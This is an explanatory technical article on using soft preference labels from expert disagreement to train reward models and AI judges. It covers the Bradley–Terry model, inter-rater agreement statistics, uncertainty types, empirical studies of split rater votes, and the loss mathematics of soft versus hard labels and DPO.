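# Soft preference labels from expert disagreement as training targets for judging AI behaviour

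## What is a soft preference label?

A soft preference label is a number between 0 and 1 that records how strongly people prefer one AI response to another, or what share of them prefer it. Developers train chatbots partly on such preferences by having people pick the better of two responses to the same message, then adjusting the model to produce more responses like the ones they picked. Most training data use hard labels, which record only the winner of each comparison as a 0 or a 1 and leave out the margin that a soft label keeps. The difference matters most for ambiguous behaviour, which competent experts may judge differently even when they have the same information.

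Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she cannot see the point of going on. One reply asks her directly whether she is thinking of suicide and gives a crisis line number. The other acknowledges what she said, asks what happened that day, and mentions the crisis line only in its last sentence. Ten clinicians read both replies, and seven prefer the first.

The hard label for this comparison is 1, because the first reply won. It would also be 1 if all ten clinicians had preferred that reply, or only six. The soft label is 0.7. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that the first reply wins. The simplest estimate is the average of several people's votes, each counted as 0 or 1. You can get the hard label from the soft one by checking whether it exceeds one half, but not the reverse.

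Even so, a label of 0.7 doesn't show which three of the ten clinicians disagreed, why they did, or how sure any of the ten was, so quite different opinions can produce the same number.

### How comparisons train models

The clinicians made pairwise comparisons, judging which of two responses to the same prompt was better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than absolute scores, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. A comparison doesn't show whether either response is good, because the rater picks the better of the two even if both are bad.

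Developers can use comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. They usually build one by adding a small final layer to a language model, then train it to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The reward model is normally used to train the policy, the model whose behaviour the developer wants to shape (here, the chatbot itself). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes both this method and a shorter one, direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

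A judge is a model that evaluates the behaviour of other models by giving a score, a label or a comparison. It can be a reward model, or an ordinary language model that receives written instructions, a prompt and two responses, as a human rater would, and writes a verdict. Using a language model this way is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, and Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some judges work from instructions alone, and others learn from human comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), part of a project to collect human preferences across many tasks and languages, reports training both conventional reward models and judges that write a critique of a response before scoring it.

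Expert labels have the most influence when they are used to train a judge. A hospital's clinicians cannot read every reply that a chatbot sends to a distressed user, but a judge trained on a few thousand of their comparisons could, and developers could then use its verdicts to train a policy or hold back a release. If the judge was trained on hard labels that mark the direct reply as simply better, it may score the gentler one as a mistake, even though three in ten clinicians would have sent it.

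Many developers already ask raters how much better one response is than the other, often on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, the most common practice is then to reduce each rating to a chosen and a rejected response before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models. It gives each response a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

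$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives the direct reply a score of 1.85 and the gentler reply a score of 1.00, the difference is 0.85. Since $e^{-0.85}$ is about 0.43, the predicted probability is 1/1.43, or about 70%, which matches the clinicians. A difference of 2.2 gives 1/1.11, or about 90%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.85 and 101 would also give 70%. In terms of odds, a difference of 0.85 is about 7 to 3, and a difference of 2.2 is about 9 to 1.

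The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from the label. A soft label of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of 0.85, but no finite gap corresponds to a label of exactly 1. This is one reason why training on soft labels differs from training on hard ones.

This assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose the clinicians prefer reply A to reply B by 7 to 3, and B to a third reply, C, by the same margin. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds to get 49 to 9, so it predicts that about 84% prefer A to C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists this "transitivity of odds" among the properties from which one can derive the whole model. Real panels' preferences need not follow this rule. Clinicians might favour A over B because it is safer, B over C because it is warmer, and C over A because it is short enough for someone in distress to read.

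Bradley (1982) illustrates the restriction in *Paired Comparisons* with four items. These form six pairs, so a model free of assumptions would need six separate probabilities, while Bradley's model has three free parameters. In his long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. Where it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed that item's comparisons. A refusal compared with several attempts to help might be such an item.

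### Measuring agreement

Studies in which several people judge the same items usually report inter-rater reliability, which is how much the raters agree. Three statistics are common measures of it.

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who sort items into categories. It measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

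Kappa depends on how lopsided the answers are as well as on how often the raters agree, so comparing it across datasets takes some care. If two clinicians compare 100 pairs of replies, agree on 80, and each favour the first reply half of the time, chance alone would give 50 agreements and kappa is 0.6. If both instead favour the first reply nine times in ten, chance alone would give 82 agreements, and the same 80 produce a kappa slightly below zero.

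Krippendorff's alpha is based on a similar idea but works with any number of raters, even if some skipped items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a graded scale, it can also treat ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

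The intraclass correlation is used for numerical ratings, such as the harmfulness of a reply on a scale from 1 to 10. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or error. If the items account for 6 units of variance and everything else for 4, the intraclass correlation for a single rater is 0.6. Some studies instead report the figure for a panel's average, so it helps to check which one a study uses. Averaging ten independent raters shrinks the 4 units to 0.4, which raises the figure for the same data to about 0.94.

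None of these statistics can distinguish considered disagreement from carelessness. Suppose ten clinicians split 7 to 3 on every one of several hundred comparisons, favouring the first reply in half of them and the second in the other half. Two clinicians picked at random would agree on about 53% of the items, and Krippendorff's alpha would be about 0.07. Ten people tossing coins would score about 0. If similar panels reliably produced the same splits, 0.7 and 0.3 would be precise measurements of the share of clinicians who prefer the first reply, but someone who regards disagreement as error would throw the data away.

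### From pork roasts to chatbots

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the model in the late 1920s for chess tournaments. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and M. E. Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley became interested through taste testing, where there is no natural scale and a taster's palate tires quickly.

Their 1952 paper contains a small example, which Bradley retells, that bears directly on soft labels. Two tasters each compared pork roasts from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first taster chose the roast from the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. With both tasters pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times out of 20 and looked much alike. Bradley traced the real effect of diet to the disagreement between the tasters. A soft label of 0.4 for the first diet, from its 8 wins in 20, would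 describe neither taster.

Labels other than 0 and 1 entered AI training as a way to record ties. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The rater could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. A preference put all of the label's weight on one clip, "equally good" gave each clip 0.5, and incomparable pairs were left out of the database. The training formula could also have used a label such as 0.7, but the procedure could not produce one, because the only intermediate label recorded one person's indifference. The raters were contractors with no special expertise, who took three to five seconds over a typical query. The researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, and so explicitly modelled some of the inconsistency in the answers as human error. *RENEW* (2026),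 which learns from comparisons of simulated behaviour, still uses labels of 0, 0.5 and 1.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced preference labels that could take any value between 0 and 1. It describes a method that Anthropic developed for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers showed a language model a conversation and two possible replies, and asked which reply was better according to a written principle, such as being less harmful. They then took the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers "(A)" and "(B)", rescaled them to add up to 1, and used them as targets for training a preference model (also called a reward model). These soft labels gave much better results than rounding to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was because the model's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that when it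 put 70% on a reply, that reply was the better one roughly 70% of the time. They report the improvement only qualitatively, so it is encouraging evidence for soft labels but fairly weak evidence about how much they help.

A second finding in the same paper complicates the first. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it typically committed to one reply, and its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited every label to between 0.4 and 0.6, which worked better than a looser limit of 0.2 to 0.8. A label of 0.6 produced this way doesn't measure anyone's degree of preference. The researchers chose that cap because training went better with it, so a soft label can improve a model without accurately recording anyone's opinion.

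The 2024 paper on geometric averaging built its method around soft labels and motivated them by the variety of human preferences, but its experiments used labels simulated with feedback from a language model. So the fractional labels in these three papers do not record disagreement among experts.

### Noise or signal

Whether such a division belongs in a label depends partly on what the label is for. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways of collecting preferences. In a prescriptive project, researchers give raters detailed guidelines that encode one set of beliefs, and they treat disagreement as misunderstanding or poor work. In a descriptive project, they let raters interpret terms such as "helpful" for themselves, and the differences between people may be what they want to study. Expert judgement does not fit neatly into either category.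 Clinicians share training and professional standards, which suggests that some of their disagreements are mistakes, but others arise where those standards leave room for judgement. Lambert still lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or signal among the field's open questions.

Three questions need answers before expert disagreement can be used as a training target. The first is what the label encodes, since 0.7 could reflect a split of seven clinicians against three or a single clinician's uncertainty. The second is how to collect the label, including how to word the question, what scale to use, and how many experts to ask. The third is whether the label is stable, so that the same clinicians, or ten others like them, would split 7 to 3 again next month.

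Taste researchers had faced the last question by the early 1950s. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) wrote that members of the small trained panels used to detect differences between foods did not always have to agree on their preferences, or even on their judgements, but each had to show that he could repeat his own.

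## What does a label of 0.7 say about the experts?

A taster who always repeats his own judgement and one who changes his mind every week can finish the season with the same tally. The clinicians' vote of 7 to 3 has the same problem, because at least five quite different panels could be behind it:

- Every clinician wavers. If you asked on many different days, each would pick the direct reply about 70% of the time.
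- The panel is firmly split. Seven clinicians always pick the direct reply and three always pick the gentler one.
- Every clinician is 70% confident that the direct reply is better, perhaps because the user's message doesn't reveal whether she has a plan.
- Every clinician thinks the direct reply is better, but only mildly.
- The panel was too small to give a good estimate. Even if clinicians in general were evenly divided, ten of them would favour the direct reply by 7 to 3 or more about 17% of the time.

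You can rule some of these out if you know how the researchers collected the label. If each clinician cast one vote, someone who was 70% confident in the direct reply would vote for it, and so would someone who found it mildly better. A panel of either kind would vote 10 to 0, giving a label of 1. Partial confidence or mild preference can produce 0.7 only if the researchers asked a graded question and averaged the answers, or if the votes were noisy.

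A label can also be a forecast of other people's preferences. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each of two answers, then averaged their estimates. An annotator could prefer the second answer herself and still estimate that seven people in ten would choose the first.

### Why more votes don't help

It is harder to tell whether individual clinicians waver or the group is firmly split. If you pick a clinician at random and ask once, the chance of a vote for the direct reply is the average of the individual clinicians' chances. That average is 0.7 if ten clinicians each have a 0.7 chance of choosing the direct reply, and also if seven always choose it and three never do. If nobody records who cast which vote, even a million more votes would measure the 0.7 more precisely without distinguishing the two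 cases.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. They give each rater a lean between −1 (always picks the second response) and +1 (always picks the first), and describe a comparison with three quantities. The average lean is $\mu$, which is 0.4 for a label of 0.7. The variance of the leans from one rater to another is $\tau$, which they call persistent disagreement. The third, $\alpha$, is how often raters have no strict preference but the form makes them choose anyway, which the model treats as a coin toss. Anonymous votes determine $\mu$ exactly. They are compatible with every combination of the other two that satisfies

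$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

For a label of 0.7, $\tau$ can therefore be anything from 0, when all ten clinicians waver equally, to 0.84, when they are firmly split. $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.6, which happens when four clinicians prefer the direct reply and the other six see no difference and choose by coin toss. About three of those six choose the direct reply, so the label is again 0.7, even though no clinician prefers the gentler reply.

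These cases call for different responses from a developer. Averaging makes sense when raters waver, but a firm split may be a reason to keep both views, and hidden ties suggest asking a better question. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three cases with matching vote shares. Even with 512 anonymous votes per comparison, a rule that had to choose the right one of these responses did about as well as guessing. Asking the same raters again would reveal $\tau$, and letting them abstain would reveal $\alpha$. But a high $\tau$ still wouldn't show why raters persistently disagree. They may hold different values, or they may have understood the task differently.

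Economists have a similar problem with inconsistent choices, which might come from mistakes or from several preferences at once. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) makes progress by assuming that there are few distinct preferences. Another option is to ask richer questions. *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* (MIT News) reports an MIT team's proof that two-way comparisons alone give no information about correlations in people's preferences, whereas rankings of three alternatives by many people do.

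### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Machine learning researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives a long introduction to both. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, and people usually call it irreducible. For example, you can't predict the next toss of a fair coin, however many times you have tossed it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. If you don't know whether a coin is fair, more tosses will help you find out.

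The five panels sort roughly as follows:

| What is behind the 0.7 | Kind of uncertainty | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Every clinician wavers | Aleatoric | Nothing, unless something about the occasion predicts the answer |
| Firm split | Aleatoric, if you don't know who will answer next | Knowing which clinician will answer |
| Every clinician is 70% confident | Epistemic, on the clinicians' side | More information about the user |
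| Mild preference | Neither; the number measures strength | Not applicable |
| Small panel | Epistemic, on the researchers' side | More clinicians |

The firm split fits the scheme worst. The next vote is as unpredictable as the toss of a weighted coin to someone who sees only anonymous votes, but it isn't uncertain at all to someone who knows the clinicians. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

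Researchers often treat all disagreement as aleatoric. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, treats several people's ratings of the same action as noisy samples of a single reward, and uses their spread to adjust the action's score. This is reasonable if the raters are unsure, but if they firmly disagree, it treats sincere opinions as measurement errors around a value that perhaps none of them holds.

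A trained judge adds uncertainty. It may output 0.7 because experts divide 7 to 3 on replies of this kind, or because its training data contained few similar replies and its estimate is poor. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that address the problem of poor estimates by giving upper and lower bounds on each score as well as a single value. Wide bounds around 0.7 would be a reason to collect more data, while narrow bounds would suggest that the experts really do disagree.

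### Where a divided panel breaks Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model allows only one of these readings. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state its assumptions in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Each response has one score, which is the same for every rater. At each judgement, random noise with a fixed spread shifts both scores, and the rater picks the response with the higher result. A label of 0.7 then means that every rater finds the first response somewhat better but would pick it only 70% of the time.

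Now take a panel in which half of the clinicians have a score difference of +3 in favour of the direct reply, and the other half have a difference of −3. Each clinician picks their own favourite about 95% of the time. The share for the direct reply is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{3}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.953) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.047) = 0.5$$

Bradley–Terry fits this label perfectly by giving the two replies equal scores, as it would if every clinician were indifferent. Indifferent clinicians would not mind which reply the chatbot sent, but half of the divided panel would strongly object whichever it sent.

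Uneven splits can be worse, because the label can favour the reply with the lower average score. Suppose seven clinicians mildly prefer the direct reply, with a score difference of +1, while three think it could do real harm, with a difference of −4. The share is 0.52, slightly in favour of the direct reply, but the average difference is −0.5, in favour of the gentler one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that nobody can reliably recover the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons, however many they collect. The average may also be the wrong target, since it assumes that one clinician's −4 and another's +1 are on the same scale.

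Cycles cause a different kind of failure. Three experts rank three replies:

- the psychiatrist prefers A, then B, then C;
- the psychologist prefers B, then C, then A;
- the crisis-line worker prefers C, then A, then B.

Each of the three experts ranks A, B and C consistently, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. A share of two thirds means odds of 2 to 1. The model multiplies the odds for A over B by the odds for B over C, so it predicts odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, for A over C, when only a third of the experts prefer A to C.

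No other choice of scores would work either. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give the exact condition in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* We must be able to assign each response a positive number so that the odds between any two responses equal the ratio of their numbers. Such ratios always multiply to 1 around a loop, but the odds here multiply to 8.

A developer who trains on these shares will still get scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed shares, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the three pairs appear equally often, the replies all get the same score. If A and B appear together twice as often as the other pairs, the fitted scores rank A first, C second and B last, which contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs. The experts' preferences are the same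 in both cases, so the ranking comes only from how often the researchers chose to compare each pair.

More data doesn't remove this kind of error. In one of their simulations, with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the true preferences fitted the model and by 6.6 when they did not.

Similarly, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes apparent incoherence in language models' own choices to a mixture of several coherent orderings. Some newer preference models, including one described in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), can represent cycles because they score each pair of responses together instead of scoring each response separately.

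### What split votes look like in practice

These examples are invented, but *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how often real votes split, and why. It studies two datasets that had been public only with each comparison's ratings combined, and releases the individual ratings.

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters judged each pair, choosing a winner or a tie and marking whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters separately scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Both datasets used crowdworkers. MultiPref recruited 189 people through the recruitment site Prolific, and HelpSteer2 recruited about 1,000 people in the United States through the data company Scale AI. MultiPref used raters' education as a sign of expertise, but neither group of raters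 resembles a panel of specialists.

The researchers called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair could have several causes.

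| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
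| | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faulty output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste and interpretation cause most disagreement, and rater error much less. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. This is good evidence against dismissing split votes as carelessness, but the samples were small, and when three of the authors independently coded 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement was just under 0.6 (kappa). They also inferred the causes from the text, so they would attribute a disagreement to verbosity whether a rater skimmed a long answer or disliked long answers.

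Clinicians judging replies to a suicidal user would probably disagree for a different mix of reasons. Length and formatting are the most common causes in the table. The refusal categories are closer to the ambiguous behaviour that experts would judge, but they vary a lot between the datasets, probably because some of MultiPref's prompts came from a collection designed to test harmlessness.

### Can a reward model tell a split from a consensus?

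A reward model ought to be less decisive on a pair that divided its raters. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. One version learned from the majority vote. Another learned from every individual vote as a separate example, which comes close to training on the share. They then measured the average probability that each reward model gave to whichever response it favoured:

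| Training data | MultiPref, raters agreed | MultiPref, raters diverged | HelpSteer2, raters agreed | HelpSteer2, raters diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| All votes | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Using every vote made the MultiPref model less decisive on all pairs, but it hardly separated the divided pairs from the rest. On HelpSteer2, the differences were in the right direction but small. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fully explain this, because it can represent a 7 to 3 split and a near-unanimous vote with different gaps. The models could have learned to separate the two but mostly didn't.

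The researchers also tested whether small score gaps could identify the divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger ready-made reward models did no better than chance on MultiPref, scoring 0.49 and 0.40.

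Their alternative predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, with a mean and a variance. They subtract one response's distribution from the other's and divide the result into bands. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training then matches the probability in each band to the proportion of raters who gave that answer. AUROC rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, while accuracy at predicting raters' choices stayed at about 66% and 68%, the same as for Bradley–Terry trained on majority votes. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached an AUROC of 0.65, with slightly lower accuracy. These are clear gains, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.62 would still make many mistakes if a developer used it to decide which replies to send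 to a panel of experts.

Language models used as judges had a similar problem. With a widely used prompt, the judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters diverged and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. When raters were divided over whether to comply with a request, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. A developer who relied on that judge would get lower scores for a cautious policy that some raters preferred.

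This work predates 2025, and language models have improved so much since then that the judge's percentages may no longer hold. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), a later paper on the difficulty with reward models, also uses the individual HelpSteer2 ratings and finds that they often form clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering around an average. A single mean and variance can't describe two camps. The paper's method can learn distributions with several peaks, and it produces them more often for responses that divided the raters.

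Fang and colleagues identify another weakness in models that predict a mean and a variance. If you double every mean and every standard deviation, all the predicted preferences stay the same, so comparisons alone can't establish how large the variance is. They add two coarse labels for each response, showing whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref and tested it on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy rose from 72% for Bradley–Terry with soft labels to between 78% and 82%, depending on where the extra labels came from. On a second benchmark, based on human preferences, the soft-label model scored 59%, higher than two of the new versions, which scored 56% and 58%. The extra labels came from other AI models, so some of the improvement may reflect what those models had already learned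 about good responses.

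## How does training on a soft label differ from training on a hard one?

Training changes a reward model's scores in small steps, and the label determines the direction of each step. Suppose the model already scores a direct reply above a gentler one. A hard label of 1 for the direct reply widens the gap at every step, however wide it is. A soft label of 0.7 widens the gap only until the model predicts a 70% probability that the direct reply is preferred, and narrows it if the prediction is higher.

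### The loss and its gradient

Let $d$ be the score of the direct reply minus the score of the gentler one, and let $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ be the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the direct reply. Training tries to minimise a loss, a number that gets larger as predictions fit the labels less well. For a label $p$, the usual choice is the cross-entropy:

$$L(d) = -p\,\ln \sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)$$

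This loss averages a penalty over the clinicians. Each one who chose the direct reply contributes $-\ln\sigma(d)$, which is small when the prediction is close to 1, and each one who chose the gentler reply contributes $-\ln(1-\sigma(d))$. With a hard label of 1, only the first term remains. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives that shorter formula as the loss for training reward models.

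The gradient shows how the loss changes as $d$ increases. The derivative of $\ln\sigma(d)$ is $1-\sigma(d)$, and the derivative of $\ln(1-\sigma(d))$ is $-\sigma(d)$, so

$$\frac{dL}{dd} = -p\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr) + (1-p)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - p$$

Training moves the gap $d$ against the gradient. The gap therefore grows when the prediction is below the label, shrinks when it is above, and stops changing when the two are equal, at $d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a label of 0.7, this gap is 0.85, as before. For a label of 1, the gradient is $\sigma(d) - 1$, which is negative for every finite $d$, so the gap never stops growing.

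If the gap is currently 2, the reward model predicts 88% for the direct reply:

| Label | Gradient at $d = 2$ | Effect on the gap | Loss at $d = 2$ | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 − 1 = −0.12 | Widens | 0.13 | 0, as $d$ goes to infinity |
| 0.7 | 0.88 − 0.7 = +0.18 | Narrows towards 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.61, at $d = 0.85$ |

The last column matters when comparing training runs, because even a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.61 on a comparison that divides people 7 to 3. A higher loss on soft labels therefore doesn't mean a worse model.

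Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, if nothing restricts the predictions, the loss is lowest when every predicted gap equals the log-odds of the true preference probability. That gap is infinite when everyone agrees. A reward model that gives each response one score can't always reach these gaps, for example when preferences are cyclic. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model doesn't remove that obstacle.

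In practice, the gaps don't become infinite either, because training stops after a limited number of steps and the same parameters have to fit thousands of comparisons. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this kind of loss can keep widening the gaps when the labels are nearly separable, meaning a model can get almost all of them right. This makes the model overconfident, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) names training on zeros and ones as one reason standard classifiers are poorly calibrated.

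However, hard labels give the same average gradient as the soft label if the dataset keeps every vote. Suppose it lists the ten clinicians' labels separately, as seven 1s and three 0s. The average gradient is then $0.7(\sigma(d)-1) + 0.3\,\sigma(d)$, which simplifies to the soft label's gradient, $\sigma(d) - 0.7$.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a simple way to stop gaps from growing forever without collecting more judgments. The developer replaces every 1 with a number such as 0.9 and every 0 with 0.1. Each gap then has a finite target, which is 2.2 for a label of 0.9.

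A smoothed label of 0.9 looks like a soft label but adds no information about the comparison. Smoothing would assign 0.9 both to a pair on which all ten clinicians agreed and to a pair on which only six did, which is too low for the first pair and much too high for the second.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared smoothing with measured labels. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many crowdworkers had sorted into ten categories, such as cat and truck. They trained an image classifier on 80% of the photographs and tested how well it predicted people's answers on the rest. The table shows averages over ten runs:

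| Training target | Cross-entropy with people's answers (lower is better) | Calibration error | Correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.73 | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Measured soft labels | 0.51 | 0.019 | 0.39 |

Smoothing the labels made the classifier less overconfident than training on majority votes did, but its uncertainty matched people's disagreement less well. That makes smoothing a poor choice for training a judge of ambiguous behaviour, because a developer who wants to know which replies divide clinicians gains little from a judge that is slightly less confident about all of them.

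### Averaging votes or sampling them

The same experiment also tested stochastic label sampling, which trains the classifier on hard labels drawn at random in proportion to the votes. The researchers draw a new label for each item before each pass through the data, so a comparison that split 7 to 3 would get a label of 1 on about 70% of passes and 0 on the others.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that sampling a hard label from the soft one minimises the same loss on average. In the earlier example with a gap of 2, the gradient is −0.12 when the sampled label is 1 and +0.88 when it is 0. The average is $0.7 \times (-0.12) + 0.3 \times 0.88$, or about +0.18, the same as with the soft label. But sampling adds noise to each step. The sampled label has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for a 7 to 3 split, 0.25 for an even split and zero for a unanimous vote. The noise is therefore greatest for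 the items on which people disagree most.

When the researchers had all the votes for each photograph, sampling and averaging gave nearly the same results, with cross-entropies of 0.505 and 0.510. They then simulated smaller panels by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per photograph. Sampling did better than averaging at every size. With five votes, for example, its cross-entropy was 0.560, compared with 0.586 for averaging. Multipass, which cycles through the actual votes in a fixed order, also did better than averaging at every size.

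The small-panel results are interesting for expert labels because expert panels are usually small, but the evidence is weak. The results come from five runs each, and none of the twelve differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Averaged labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that chance had a large influence. The reason for any advantage isn't clear either, since both methods have the same target on average. Models trained on hard votes settled in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters affect the loss less, and this may help when the target is a poor estimate.

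The benefit of drawing new labels often is clearer. With a fresh draw on every pass, the cross-entropy was 0.503. It rose to 0.546 when the researchers kept each draw for 5 passes, 0.605 for 10, and 0.669 for 50. One fixed vote per item is a poor substitute for the full set of votes, at least for a model that trains long enough to memorise it. Developers usually train language models for only a few passes over preference data, so they would get closer to multipass by including each expert's vote as a separate example.

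### Direct preference optimization

So far $d$ has been the difference between two scores from a reward model. DPO, introduced in May 2023, uses the same loss to train the policy itself, calculating the scores from the policy's own probabilities. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open at the time, and that it took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work.

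The derivation, which Liu and colleagues set out step by step, starts from the goal of RLHF: a high reward $r$ for the policy $\pi$, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, or reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of that penalty. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the best policy under this goal is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

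where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy makes each response more or less likely than before, depending on its reward. We can turn the formula round to calculate the reward from the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other:

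$$d = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]$$

DPO uses this $d$ in the loss $-\ln\sigma(d)$. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) writes this loss as a cross-entropy between the label and the preference probability that the policy implies, so a soft label could replace the hard one.

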